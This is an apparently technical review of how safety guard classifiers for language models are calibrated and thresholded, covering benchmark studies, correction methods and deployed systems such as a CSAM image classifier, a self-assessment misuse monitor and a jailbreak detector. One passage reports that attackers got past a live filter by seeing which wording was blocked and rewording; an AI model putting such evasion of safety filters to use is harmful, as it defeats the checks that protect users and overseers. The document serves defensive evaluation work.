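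Two of the seven prompt sets, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts, which distorts the averages. On such a set, a model has an ECE of zero only if it scores every item 1.0. A score of 0.9 counts as an error of 10 points, even if exactly 90% of items with that score are unsafe in mixed traffic. Without these two sets, the six models that judge prompts average between 15.5% and 20.7%, so they differ much less than they do in the table. Aegis-Guard Permissive then has the lowest error, followed by WildGuard.

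The same caution applies to the jailbreak attempts, which are probably all or nearly all harmful. Across the six models that judge both prompts and responses, ECE averaged 50.8% on these prompts and about 20% on the responses to them. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on the prompts but an ECE of 34.9%. The scores clearly don't transfer to attacks, though part of the gap probably comes from the class balance.

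Calibration also varied with the chatbot that wrote the response. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers from Solar. Each chatbot contributed only 33 to 69 responses, and small samples inflate ECE. A perfectly calibrated model that gave 33 items a confidence of 0.9 would show an ECE of about 4% on average, because the observed accuracy would rarely be exactly 90%. Chance can explain some of the variation, but not the 39-point difference between Llama 2 and Solar.

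### Three corrections to the scores

Liu and colleagues tested three ways to correct the scores of an already trained model, all of which adjust the gap between the two label logits, $g = z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}}$.

Temperature scaling divides the gap by a constant $T$:

$$g_{\text{TS}} = \frac{g}{T}$$

A developer chooses the temperature $T$ that makes the correct labels of a validation set most probable. Temperatures above 1 pull scores towards 0.5, which reduces overconfidence.

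Contextual calibration feeds the model a blank input, such as a single space, and treats whatever preference it shows as bias. It divides each label's probability by that label's probability on the blank input. Once the results are rescaled to add up to 1, this is the same as subtracting the blank input's gap, $g_0$:

$$g_{\text{CC}} = g - g_0$$

Batch calibration estimates the bias from a batch of real but unlabelled items. With $\bar p$ as the average unsafe score in the batch,

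$$g_{\text{BC}} = g - \ln\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}$$

The question about opening a car door has an invented gap of −0.4. Llama Guard 3 gives a blank prompt an unsafe score of 0.095, which corresponds to a gap of about −2.25. This example also assumes that $T$ is 2 and the average unsafe score in the batch is 0.30.

| Correction | New gap | New score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.40 | 0.40 | Safe |
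| Temperature scaling | −0.40 / 2 = −0.20 | 0.45 | Safe |
| Contextual calibration | −0.40 + 2.25 = 1.85 | 0.86 | Unsafe |
| Batch calibration | −0.40 + 0.85 = 0.45 | 0.61 | Unsafe |

Temperature scaling divides the gap between the two labels' logits by a positive number, which can't change the gap's sign, so every label stays the same at a threshold of 0.5. Labels can change at other thresholds. For example, an item with a score of 0.20 passes at a threshold of 0.3, but a temperature of 2 raises its score to 0.33 and the software blocks it. A developer who rescales the scores therefore has to convert the threshold too.

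The other two corrections, contextual calibration and batch calibration, can change labels because they are equivalent to changing the threshold. After contextual calibration, a score exceeds 0.5 exactly when the original score exceeded the blank input's score. For Llama Guard 3, this lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.095. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so its threshold falls to 0.005. Aegis-Guard Defensive rates a blank prompt as more likely unsafe than safe, so its threshold rises to about 0.71. Batch calibration moves the threshold to the batch's average score.

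### Where the corrections helped

Contextual calibration lowered average ECE on prompts for five of the six models, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it works especially well there. But that conclusion depends on the two sets that contain only harmful prompts. Lowering the threshold raises every score, which can only improve the result on a set where the correct score is always 1. The right half of the table excludes those two sets.

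| Model | Seven sets: original | Seven sets: contextual | Five mixed sets: original | Five mixed sets: contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 25.8 | 19.7 | 17.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 20.0 | 20.7 | 22.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 19.2 | 19.9 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 22.7 | 21.7 | 19.7 | 15.2 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 22.0 | 21.8 | 15.5 | 15.7 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 24.1 | 18.1 | 33.7 |

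On the mixed sets, contextual calibration helped only Llama Guard and Aegis-Guard Defensive. On responses, it again helped only these two of the nine models, and it raised MD-Judge's ECE from 11.4% to 33.3%. Scoring a blank input is an easy way to test for a strong built-in bias, but there is no good reason to expect a model's score for an empty message to be the right threshold for real ones.

Batch calibration in effect assumes that unbiased scores average about 0.5 across a batch. If the batch is mostly harmful or mostly harmless, the method removes real information along with the bias. On SimpleSafetyTests, it raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 7.6% to 24.9%. Live traffic is usually mostly harmless, so batch calibration would be risky there too. On responses, where most test sets are closer to balanced, it helped five of the nine models, generally by small amounts.

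Temperature scaling lowered average ECE on responses for eight of the nine models, usually by 1 to 3 points, but had little effect on the averages for prompts. One reason is that most benchmarks had no validation set, so Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on XSTest and used it for all of them. The gains were larger when they instead fitted it on 100 examples from WildGuardMix and tested it on the matching test set.

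| Model and task | Original | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.6 | 26.0 | 19.9 |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 20.5 | 20.4 | 16.4 |
| Llama Guard, responses | 14.2 | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Llama Guard 3, responses | 11.1 | 13.0 | 8.6 |

A hundred labelled examples from the right source reduced the error more than 450 from another source. The 16% error on prompts is still large. Adjusting a single temperature can make a model's scores less extreme, but it can't correct a bias towards "safe" because it never moves a score across 0.5.

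### Scores for answers that depend on the question

Part of the error on responses comes from the model judging the prompt instead of the response. Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, replaced every response with a single space, and had the Llama Guard models classify the response. Llama Guard's average probability of "safe" was 62.1% after safe prompts and 29.0% after unsafe ones. For Llama Guard 3, the figures were 62.9% and 16.4%. A blank response contains nothing harmful, so the models were largely classifying the prompt.

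A model may never have seen an empty answer in training. *Safety Reconstructed* reports a more realistic version of the test, which used 250 real responses labelled safe. The researchers paired each response once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe prompt, then measured how much more often the model flagged the response when the prompt was unsafe.

| Model | Increase in "unsafe" verdicts |
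|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 42.4 points |
| WildGuard | 30.8 points |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.8 points |
| NemoGuard | 0.4 points |
| ShieldGemma | 0.0 points |

An increase of 42 points seems too large to be explained by context legitimately changing what a response means, as when "Yes, go ahead" is harmless after one question and harmful after another. ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, an NVIDIA guard model, use separate templates for prompts and responses, which may be why they avoid the problem. For the other models, a threshold on the response score also partly filters by prompt. A company that blocks harmful prompts before they reach the chatbot changes the mix of prompts behind the responses, so it should set the response threshold using conversations that passed the first check.

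### Training a model to score paraphrases alike

A score is also hard to trust if it changes with the wording. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, give an example in which a guard model rated the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" safe with a probability of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. They trained six guard models to be more consistent, without using any safety labels:

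1. A small language model wrote paraphrases of each response, and the same model removed those it judged to have a different meaning.
2. The guard model scored every paraphrase in a set.
3. The researchers computed one target score for the set.
4. Training pulled each paraphrase's score towards that target.

Using the average score as the target pushed models towards calling everything safe, so Pinneri and Louizos choose the target based on how the scores are skewed. If a few paraphrases seem much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile of the safety scores, which is close to the less safe majority. If a few seem much less safe, it is the 75th percentile. If the scores are symmetrical, it is the 40th percentile, which is slightly cautious.

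The training had no calibration target, but calibration changed anyway. The table gives ECE on BeaverTails responses, in percent.

| Model | Original | Temperature scaling | Paraphrase training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 28.7 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 12.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 25.6 | 17.4 | 18.2 | 11.8 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 4.7 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 8.7 | 8.7 | 13.0 | 4.5 |
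| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.4 | 32.2 | 42.8 | 22.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 48.4 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 23.7 |

Pinneri and Louizos report that paraphrase training lowers expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 40%, but the largest reduction in their results is about 35%. Paraphrase training increased ECE for both Granite Guardian models, and temperature scaling alone gave a lower ECE than paraphrase training alone on all six models. Temperature scaling might have done even better with a higher temperature limit, because the fitted temperature for the Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models was 5, the highest value allowed.

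Combining the two methods gave the lowest error for five of the six models, which is the best argument for the training. The training also raised accuracy by two to three points for both sizes of Llama Guard, which temperature scaling can't do. But a lower ECE doesn't always mean better verdicts. The ShieldGemma models were right on only 48% to 49% of responses before and after training, so their ECE fell mostly because they became less confident in verdicts that were wrong about half the time.

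The gain in consistency is also less clear than it first appears. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the flip rate (the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase got the opposite label) fell from 59.1% to 50.0% among responses scored below 0.5, but rose from 0.5% to 1.6% among those scored as safe. The flip rate for responses scored as safe also rose for four of the other five models. The headline results are averages of the flip rates in separate score bands. Temperature scaling changes no labels, but it lowers that average for some models merely by moving responses between bands.

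### Asking which label explains the text

*Safety Reconstructed* changes what the guard model predicts. Its model, LLaDA-Guard, doesn't choose the next token after the text. It assumes first that the text is unsafe and then that it is safe, and measures how well each assumption predicts the words:

$$s(x) = \ln P(x\mid \text{unsafe}) - \ln P(x\mid \text{safe})$$

This is the first term in the log-odds version of Bayes' rule, the part that doesn't depend on how common harm is. The guard estimates it with a masked diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words anywhere in a text. The guard gives the model one of the labels, hides 15% of the text, and records the probability the model assigns to the hidden words. It does this three times for each label and compares the averages.

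If half of all texts are unsafe, applying the logistic function to $s$ gives the probability that a text is unsafe. For any other base rate, a developer first adds that rate's log-odds to $s$, which gives the right probability if the model's estimates are accurate.

The lowest average ECE the researchers report among 13 models on seven test sets is 8.75%. One of those sets contains only harmless prompts, so giving low scores improves a model's ECE on it, just as giving high scores does on HarmBench. The table therefore averages ECE over the other six sets. The last column gives AUPRC on the same six sets, as a measure of ranking.

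| Model | ECE | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 7.7% | 92.7 |
| WildGuard 7B | 8.8% | 92.7 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 8.9% | 90.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.8% | 87.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 12.2% | 94.1 |

LLaDA-Guard still has the lowest average ECE, but only by about one point. It has the lowest ECE on just one of the individual test sets, and its error on OpenAI Moderation is 16.0%, more than twice Llama Guard 3's. Its average is good because none of its results are very bad. Qwen3Guard's error may be partly due to the researchers' choice of strict mode.

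It is also unclear whether the new method caused the improvement. The researchers compared it with a version of LLaDA-Guard that predicts the label directly from the same weights, and the new method gave better F1 and AUPRC on every set, but they didn't report that version's ECE. Training had prepared those weights for the new method, so a fairer control would be a second copy trained to predict labels.

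### Training on observed frequencies

Ordinary training labels mark each example as either safe or unsafe. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead trained a guard model on frequencies, such as "unsafe 30% of the time". The model uses the beginning of a chatbot's answer to estimate the probability that the finished answer will be unsafe.

To create a training target, the researchers stopped a chatbot after 5 to 15 tokens and let it finish the answer 16 times, with random sampling. A classifier called CalibEval labeled each finished answer safe or unsafe. The target was the share labeled unsafe, so 4 of 16 gave a target of 0.25. ProbGuard then learned to predict this share from the prompt and the probabilities the chatbot had assigned to its 50 most likely tokens at each step.

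Huang and colleagues tested three chatbots on three data sets. For Qwen3-8B's answers on one data set, with ten tokens visible, ProbGuard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.5%, compared with 9.8% for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard and 42.0% for Llama Guard 3. They describe ProbGuard as the best in all nine combinations of chatbot and data set. It did have the best Brier score (the mean squared difference between prediction and target) in all nine, but it had the best ECE in only eight. A method called ShieldHead had a slightly better ECE in the ninth.

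Llama Guard 3 estimates whether the text it is given breaks a policy, while ProbGuard estimates what a particular chatbot will do next. These figures therefore don't show that ProbGuard is better calibrated for an ordinary guard model's task. If a chatbot is about to refuse a harmful request, a low score is right for ProbGuard's task, but a guard model that scores the request itself will give a high one.

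CalibEval produced both the training targets and the test targets, so the researchers tested ProbGuard against the same standard it was trained on. CalibEval agreed with one data set's own labels on 94.3% of answers. GPT-5 flagged 41.4% of the answers labeled safe in that data set, so another judge could have produced very different frequencies.

Sixteen samples give only a rough estimate of a small risk. If 5% of possible continuations are unsafe, there is a 44% chance that all 16 samples are safe and the target is zero. These errors average out in training across many similar examples, but not for a single test item. When the researchers used 128 samples instead, 3.6% of verdicts changed.

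Ordinary guard models could still benefit if several people labeled each text and developers trained on the share who called it unsafe instead of on the majority vote. If three of ten annotators saw a violation, the training target would be 0.3, and a threshold could then separate that text from one that nobody objected to.

### General-purpose models compared with guard models

Hu's Safety-Flag benchmark tests both kinds of model on the same set of about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. The six general-purpose models chose A to flag an item or B to let it pass, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Hu computed a second confidence score from the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B", then fitted a temperature for this score on half the items and tested it on the rest. The results are percentages.

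| Model | False positive rate | Missed harmful items | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, token probability after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2 | 7.5 | 16.8 | 10.5 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1 | 26.1 | 19.5 | 8.6 | 5.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3 | 10.2 | 19.7 | 16.6 | 3.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8 | 54.1 | 12.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
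| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8 | 7.7 | 36.8 | 18.9 | 11.8 |

Temperature scaling worked far better here than in Liu and colleagues' tests. Hu fitted each temperature on items from the same benchmarks as the test items, and allowed values above 5, which five of the six models needed. But scaling left both error rates in the table unchanged, and Llama-3.1-8B still flags 85% of harmless items. Only about 52% of the items it flags are harmful, so scaling mostly moves its confidence close to 0.5. Subtracting a constant from the gap, as well as dividing it by the temperature, would let the correction change how readily the model flags.

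Hu found that stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than token probability for all six models. But token probability was better for all six at ranking verdicts so that the least confident were the most likely to be wrong. Chegini and colleagues' preference for token probabilities is consistent with the second result, because they measured recall at a strict limit on false positives, which depends on ranking. Token probabilities with a fitted temperature therefore look like the better choice where a provider supplies them.

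Token probabilities can still reflect the answer format more than the content. When Hu swapped the answer letters, so that A meant letting the item pass, Gemma-2-9B's false positive rate on WildGuard prompts fell from 25% to 6% and its miss rate rose from 12% to 30%. Rewording the policy had less effect on Gemma, but it cut Llama-3.1-8B's false positive rate on XSTest from 97% to 49%. A temperature fitted on one version of the prompt may therefore not suit another.

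The four guard models were better calibrated than the average general-purpose model when measured on uncorrected scores, with one benchmark about everyday morality left out. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was 7.6% for Aegis-Guard, 9.2% for WildGuard, 15.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 17.8% for ShieldGemma 9B, against a general-purpose average of 20.5%. Aegis-Guard and WildGuard had an advantage because each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the benchmarks. ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items, many of them in categories its policy doesn't cover.

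This is weak evidence for choosing a guard model for its calibration. Fitting one temperature brought the expected calibration error (ECE) of five of the six general-purpose models to about 5% or below, lower than any guard model's uncorrected ECE. The guard models' lower false positive rates are a more practical advantage, at 3.8% to 18.7% compared with an average of 32.9% for the general-purpose models, although a different threshold could change those too.

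### What an average calibration error hides

OLMo-2-7B has one of the lowest expected calibration errors (ECE) in Hu's table but misses more than half of the harmful items, partly because the ECE averages over harmful and harmless items. OLMo's ECE was 31.0% on harmful items alone and 6.3% on harmless ones, while Llama-3.1-8B's was 3.0% and 73.0%. These separate figures show whether a model tends to rate items as harmful or harmless, but they aren't a fair test of calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated model has errors within each class, because 20% of the items it scores at 0.8 are harmless and have the same score as the harmful ones.

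Averaging over all scores causes a more serious problem for anyone setting a threshold. Suppose 9,800 of 10,000 items score close to 0 or 1 and those scores are exactly right. The other 200 score about 0.5, but only 10% of them are unsafe. Their error is 40 points, but they make up 2% of the items, so the ECE is

$$0.02 \times 0.40 = 0.008$$

A classifier can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.8%, which looks excellent, and still give misleading scores near the threshold. Suppose it scores 200 items at about 0.5, but only 20 of them are harmful. A developer who set the threshold at 0.4, expecting half of those items to be harmful, would block 180 harmless ones. The ECE can still be low because it is an average over all items, and guard models give most items scores near 0 or 1. The range where a threshold is likely to fall therefore often has few items and little weight in the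 average.

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists several alternatives. Maximum calibration error is the error in the worst bin, which would be 40% here, but a bin with only a few items can have a large error by chance. The Brier score and negative log-likelihood evaluate each prediction separately, and negative log-likelihood penalises confident mistakes heavily. Both combine calibration with the ability to tell safe items from unsafe ones, and neither measures performance specifically at the threshold.

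Labeling only items whose scores fall near the intended threshold directly checks whether those scores are accurate. About 385 labels are enough to estimate the share of these items that is unsafe to within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence. If 2% of traffic scores in that range, a random sample of all traffic would need more than 19,000 labels to include that many. Measuring recall still requires looking for harmful items among those with low scores.

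Published figures for expected calibration error (ECE) are hard to compare across studies. For Llama Guard 3, Liu and colleagues report 13.9% on OpenAI Moderation, 14.5% on ToxicChat and 13.9% on XSTest, while *Safety Reconstructed* reports 7.1%, 7.7% and 7.7% on the same benchmarks. Both describe binning by confidence, so the difference probably comes from the prompt template, the number of bins or the data preparation. A difference of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated, unless one study measured both in the same way.

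A well-calibrated model can still rank items poorly. *Safety Reconstructed* found that on ToxicChat, Llama Guard 3's scores were closer to the observed frequencies than those of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard (ECE of 7.7% versus 12.0%), but Qwen3Guard was much better at ranking toxic prompts above harmless ones (AUPRC of 89.8 versus 57.9). Qwen3Guard would be the better starting point for a company with some labelled traffic, because a correction fitted on those labels can make its scores more accurate, but a similar correction wouldn't improve Llama Guard 3's ranking.

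## Reports from classifiers in use

Unlike a benchmark, live traffic comes with few correct labels, so companies that run classifiers on it measure success in other ways, and their figures are hard to compare. Four recent accounts show how developers combine training with thresholds. OpenAI (2026) published a model card for an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Anthropic has its chatbot Claude assess each conversation after replying. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) documents two open guard models from the company Astroware. 0DIN's *Calibrating SusFactor for Your Traffic* is a vendor's guide for customers who screen prompts for jailbreaks and prompt injection.

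| Classifier | What the developer trained | What has a threshold | Who sets it | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's image classifier | A classifier for new images | A score for each image | The organisation using it | Number of flags compared with an older tool; partners' reviews |
| Anthropic's self-assessment | Claude, to write a structured verdict | A number that allows a 1% false positive rate | Anthropic | Agreement with a stronger classifier |
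| HaloGuard 1.0 | A language model, to generate one of 75 labels | The score of each label | Astroware | F1 and error rates on benchmarks |
| SusFactor | A text encoder with a small classifier on top | A suspicion score | The customer | Recall and false positive rate on the customer's traffic |

### The same catch with fewer flags

OpenAI trained and evaluated its classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US nonprofit that holds data from past cases. Other software already matches uploads against known images, so this classifier is meant to recognise new ones. It outputs a score that guides human reviewers, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026).

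Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports results on images that users had uploaded. OpenAI estimated that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer of these images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. It also reported that flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse. This follows from the first estimate, because if the number of correct flags stays the same and the total number of flags falls to 52% of what it was, precision rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

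Comparing two classifiers when they catch the same amount of abuse is fairer than comparing their default settings. But readers can't work out either tool's precision from the ratio, since a rise from 5% to 10% and a rise from 45% to 86% would both fit. They can't work out recall either, since two tools that each found half of the abuse could have the same ratio as two that each found 95%. Reviewers can measure precision by checking the flagged images, but to measure recall they would have to find the abusive images that both tools passed.

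In *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), ROOST, which makes free review software and worked with OpenAI on the launch, credits the model card with explaining why precision on real traffic can differ greatly from precision on a held-out test set. Abusive images are far rarer among ordinary uploads than in a test set, and the harmless images may be easier or harder to classify. ROOST argues that organisations need this information to choose thresholds and plan how many reviewers to employ. OpenAI approves only organisations that can review flagged images and report them, so a false alarm should mainly take up a reviewer's time.

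Three early partners each reported a different measure:

- At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. This is precision above a high threshold.
- At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This depends on the company's rules for banning users as well as on the classifier.
- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. This is recall on one kind of material.

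Nobody can combine these into an operating point, because each comes from different images and possibly a different threshold.

The card also gives recall by demographic group, which Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) examine in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. The classifier's main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black and 84.5% to 90.3% of those in the other racial groups. Its miss rate was therefore 2.5 to 4 times as high for images tagged as Black. A lower threshold could narrow the gap without adding many false alarms only if the missed images still score above most harmless ones.

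### Agreement with a stronger classifier

In Anthropic's system, software adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies. Claude then writes an assessment of whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, and gives the reasons for its view. The server reuses its stored computations for the conversation, so it doesn't have to process the whole text again.

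凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), a Chinese press summary of the work, describes two stages of training. In the first, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. Training counted only errors in the assessment, so Claude didn't learn to imitate the harmful requests. In the second, reinforcement learning scored six things: the format, the verdict, the category, the subcategory, whether Claude had refused, and how close the review priority was to the stronger model's.

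Zhang and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5's assessments with the verdicts of a stronger prompted classifier. With false positives held to 1%, Claude caught 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of those with high priority. Ovalle and colleagues point out that a written yes-or-no verdict has only one false positive rate, so a team can't directly trade missed violations against false alarms. Reporting recall at 1% therefore suggests that Zhang and colleagues set a cut-off on some number, probably either the review priority or the probability of the token that flags the conversation. If they used the priority, a scale with few values might have no cut-off that gives exactly 1%. Chegini and colleagues found this problem with stated confidence.

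These figures use a stronger classifier as the reference, so a "false positive" is a flagged conversation that the stronger classifier passed. Some of those could be real misuse. Zhang and colleagues say that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. If the reference classifier also missed such cases, the test would count them as false positives.

Self-assessment caught 78% of the harmful conversations that the stronger classifier found, not 78% of all of them. If the stronger classifier finds 80% of all harmful conversations, that is 62% of the total. Self-assessment could catch none or all of the other 20%, so its true recall could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. According to 凤凰网, self-assessment also inherits blind spots from the model used to train it. If the stronger classifier shares those blind spots, the test can't detect them.

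The Chinese summary includes two more experiments relevant to how far the result generalizes. The first tested four model sizes, and recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. In the second, the researchers removed all training examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud. Recall on the missing kind of harm hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% to 90% or higher. This is encouraging because classifiers often do worse on categories absent from training, though the teacher's rules may still have shaped what Claude learned about harm in general.

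The system works less well as a live filter. When the researchers used it to block attacks immediately, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which wording was blocked and try another. Anthropic instead uses the assessments to find accounts for later review. Recall measured on past conversations therefore poorly predicts recall against people who can see the verdict and respond.

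### A threshold for each category

Astroware determined much of HaloGuard's behaviour through its training data, then set thresholds on the finished models, which have 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. The developers wrote 46 policies and used language models to generate about 1.26 million labelled prompts from them. For each harmful subcategory, they also generated harmless prompts with the same topic and vocabulary but a legitimate purpose, such as prompts about fire investigation to match those about arson. In the final data, 35% is harmful.

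They found that the mix of training data matters a great deal. In an early version, they translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, and the model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It gave the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" a near-certain probability of being unsafe. Any threshold that let such prompts through would also have passed truly harmful ones. In another version, translated safe prompts grew to 65.6% of the data, and recall on English benchmarks fell, which is the direction Bayes' rule predicts.

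The finished model generates one of 75 labels, each combining a verdict with a policy category. The developers then used held-out data to choose a separate threshold for each label, favouring recall for the most dangerous categories and fewer false alarms for categories with many legitimate uses. They call this calibration, but it sets how strict the classifier is. If the software checks only the label the model generates, these thresholds can make a category more lenient but not stricter, as with YuFeng-XGuard.

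Separate thresholds also make the total false positive rate harder to control. HaloGuard has 29 harmful policies. If each policy wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless prompts and no two policies flagged the same one, the classifier would flag 5.8% of harmless prompts. A developer who tunes each category separately should therefore count how many harmless prompts at least one category flags.

Long inputs create the same problem. HaloGuard splits them into overlapping windows and flags the whole input if any window looks unsafe. A text of 10,000 tokens needs about four windows. If each window had a false positive rate of 4.3% and errors were independent, HaloGuard would flag 16% of harmless texts of that length. The real figure should be lower because errors in overlapping windows probably coincide. But a threshold chosen on short prompts will still be stricter on long ones.

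On seven English benchmarks, the smaller model has an average F1 of 90.9, a false positive rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5%. The larger model's operating point is unclear because one table gives it a false positive rate of 4.7% and a miss rate of 7.7%, while another gives 3.5% and 9.6%. The developers likewise describe its advantage as better recall in one place and better precision in another. Its F1 is about 92 in both versions, so the conflict does not show up in F1.

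The smaller model's results by language show a much bigger difference in strictness.

| Languages | Harmful share of training data | False positive rate | Missed harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 26.7% | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic-script | 27.7% | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% | 8.7% |
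| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% | 5.8% |

The developers compare these false positive rates with the 4.3% from the seven English benchmarks and conclude that the model flags too much in every other language group. But the table's English rate is also about five times that 4.3%, and only the Southeast Asian and Indic groups have noticeably higher rates than English in the table.

The developers partly attribute the results for the two worst groups to their small share of harmful training examples. But three groups with an even smaller share do far better, and by Bayes' rule, fewer harmful examples should lead to fewer flags. The quality or variety of the harmless examples is a more likely cause. For Indic languages, the developers propose adding more and cleaner harmless examples near the policy boundary. Raising the threshold for these languages would be an easier first test, and a small loss of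 recall would be acceptable because the model catches about 94% of harmful Indic prompts. HaloGuard's thresholds vary by label, not by language, so this would need another set of thresholds.

Astroware also re-examined 1,420 of the models' apparent mistakes and judged the benchmark's label wrong in 731 of them. This correction lowered the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. The developers call the corrected figures conservative because they didn't review every mistake. But they reviewed none of the answers scored as correct, and some of those must have matched a wrong label. If harmless prompts are often labeled harmful in the benchmark, as the developers argue, some of the flags counted as correct are false alarms. Reviewing a random sample of all verdicts would have counted label errors that raised the models' scores as well as those that lowered them.

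### Thresholds that customers set

Customers set SusFactor's threshold themselves. The classifier returns a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and the customer's software blocks or reviews any prompt that reaches the threshold. The hosted service also returns a yes-or-no verdict using a default threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, 0DIN reports 88% recall and a 9% false positive rate. 0DIN warns that if 1% of prompts are attacks, only about one flag in eleven will be correct, and it advises against automatic blocking at the default unless the customer accounts for this.

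The guide tells customers to label a few hundred prompts from their own traffic, score them, and compare recall and false positives at a range of thresholds. It sets a minimum of 100 attacks and 100 harmless prompts, and recommends at least 1,000 of each for finer distinctions. The tuning set must not overlap with SusFactor's training data, or the scores will look more accurate than they are. 0DIN lists three public datasets to exclude, including WildChat, a collection of real users' prompts that a new customer without traffic might otherwise use. The underlying model also learned from jailbreak data that 0DIN can't fully list, so private traffic is the safest source.

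Finding enough attacks in that traffic is difficult. If 1% of prompts are attacks, 300 random prompts contain about three, and a customer would need to label about 10,000 to find 100. Searching only the prompts with high scores is quicker, but it overstates recall because it misses attacks that SusFactor scored low.

A customer also has to adjust the error counts to match the share of attacks in real traffic before weighing the two kinds of error. The guide suggests multiplying the number of missed attacks and the number of false alarms by how bad each is, then minimising the sum. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a one-point rise in the miss rate is as bad as a 20-point rise in the false alarm rate on a balanced tuning set, but only as bad as a rise of about a fifth of a point in traffic with 1% attacks. Using the raw counts from the tuning set would therefore make the threshold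 much too low.

Most scores lie close to 0 or 1, which limits what adjusting the threshold can do. Moving it slightly around 0.5 changes little, while a very low false positive rate requires a threshold near 0.99, which loses much of the recall.

0DIN's guide suggests using two thresholds, with automatic blocking above the higher one and human review between them. It gives 0.9 as an example of the higher threshold, but the customer has to check that few enough harmless prompts score above it. If 1% of prompts are attacks and the classifier catches 80% of them, the false positive rate must be below about 0.09% for nine in ten blocks to be correct. Confirming this with 95% confidence takes more than 3,300 harmless prompts with no false alarms, well above the guide's recommended sample.

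The sample code could understate this uncertainty because it estimates a range by repeatedly resampling the labelled prompts. If none of 300 harmless prompts reaches the threshold, no resample contains a false alarm either, and the code reports a range of 0% to 0%. The true rate could still be close to 1%, by the rule from Tong and colleagues.

A second classifier can replace the reviewers. Anthropic checks every exchange with a classifier that uses little computation, and sends only the flagged exchanges to a more accurate one that uses more. The first classifier can have a lower threshold because most of its false alarms only add computation and don't cause refusals. The second classifier can't recover anything the first one missed, so recall matters most in the first stage.

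### Upkeep and audit

Retraining a small guard model takes little computing time. Astroware trained its two models in 8 and 31 hours on two H100 graphics processors. Preparing over a million prompts and checking them for wrong labels, refusals and bad translations probably took more work. Retraining also changes the scores, so the developer has to choose new thresholds for every label.

OpenAI says it can update a written policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. Its internal model, Safety Reasoner, reads the policy as it judges each item. The company often launches products with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. This method takes a lot of computing power, and safety reasoning has used up to 16% of the total in some recent launches. Self-assessment adds less than 2% to the cost of running Claude, according to 凤凰网, but Anthropic has to train that ability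 into the model.

A launch policy can also override any fine adjustment. Anthropic deliberately released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because harmful and legitimate research can look alike. For biology, this is similar to setting the threshold close to zero, which gives very high recall and a very high false positive rate. Anthropic accepted the false positives so that it could release the model for other uses.

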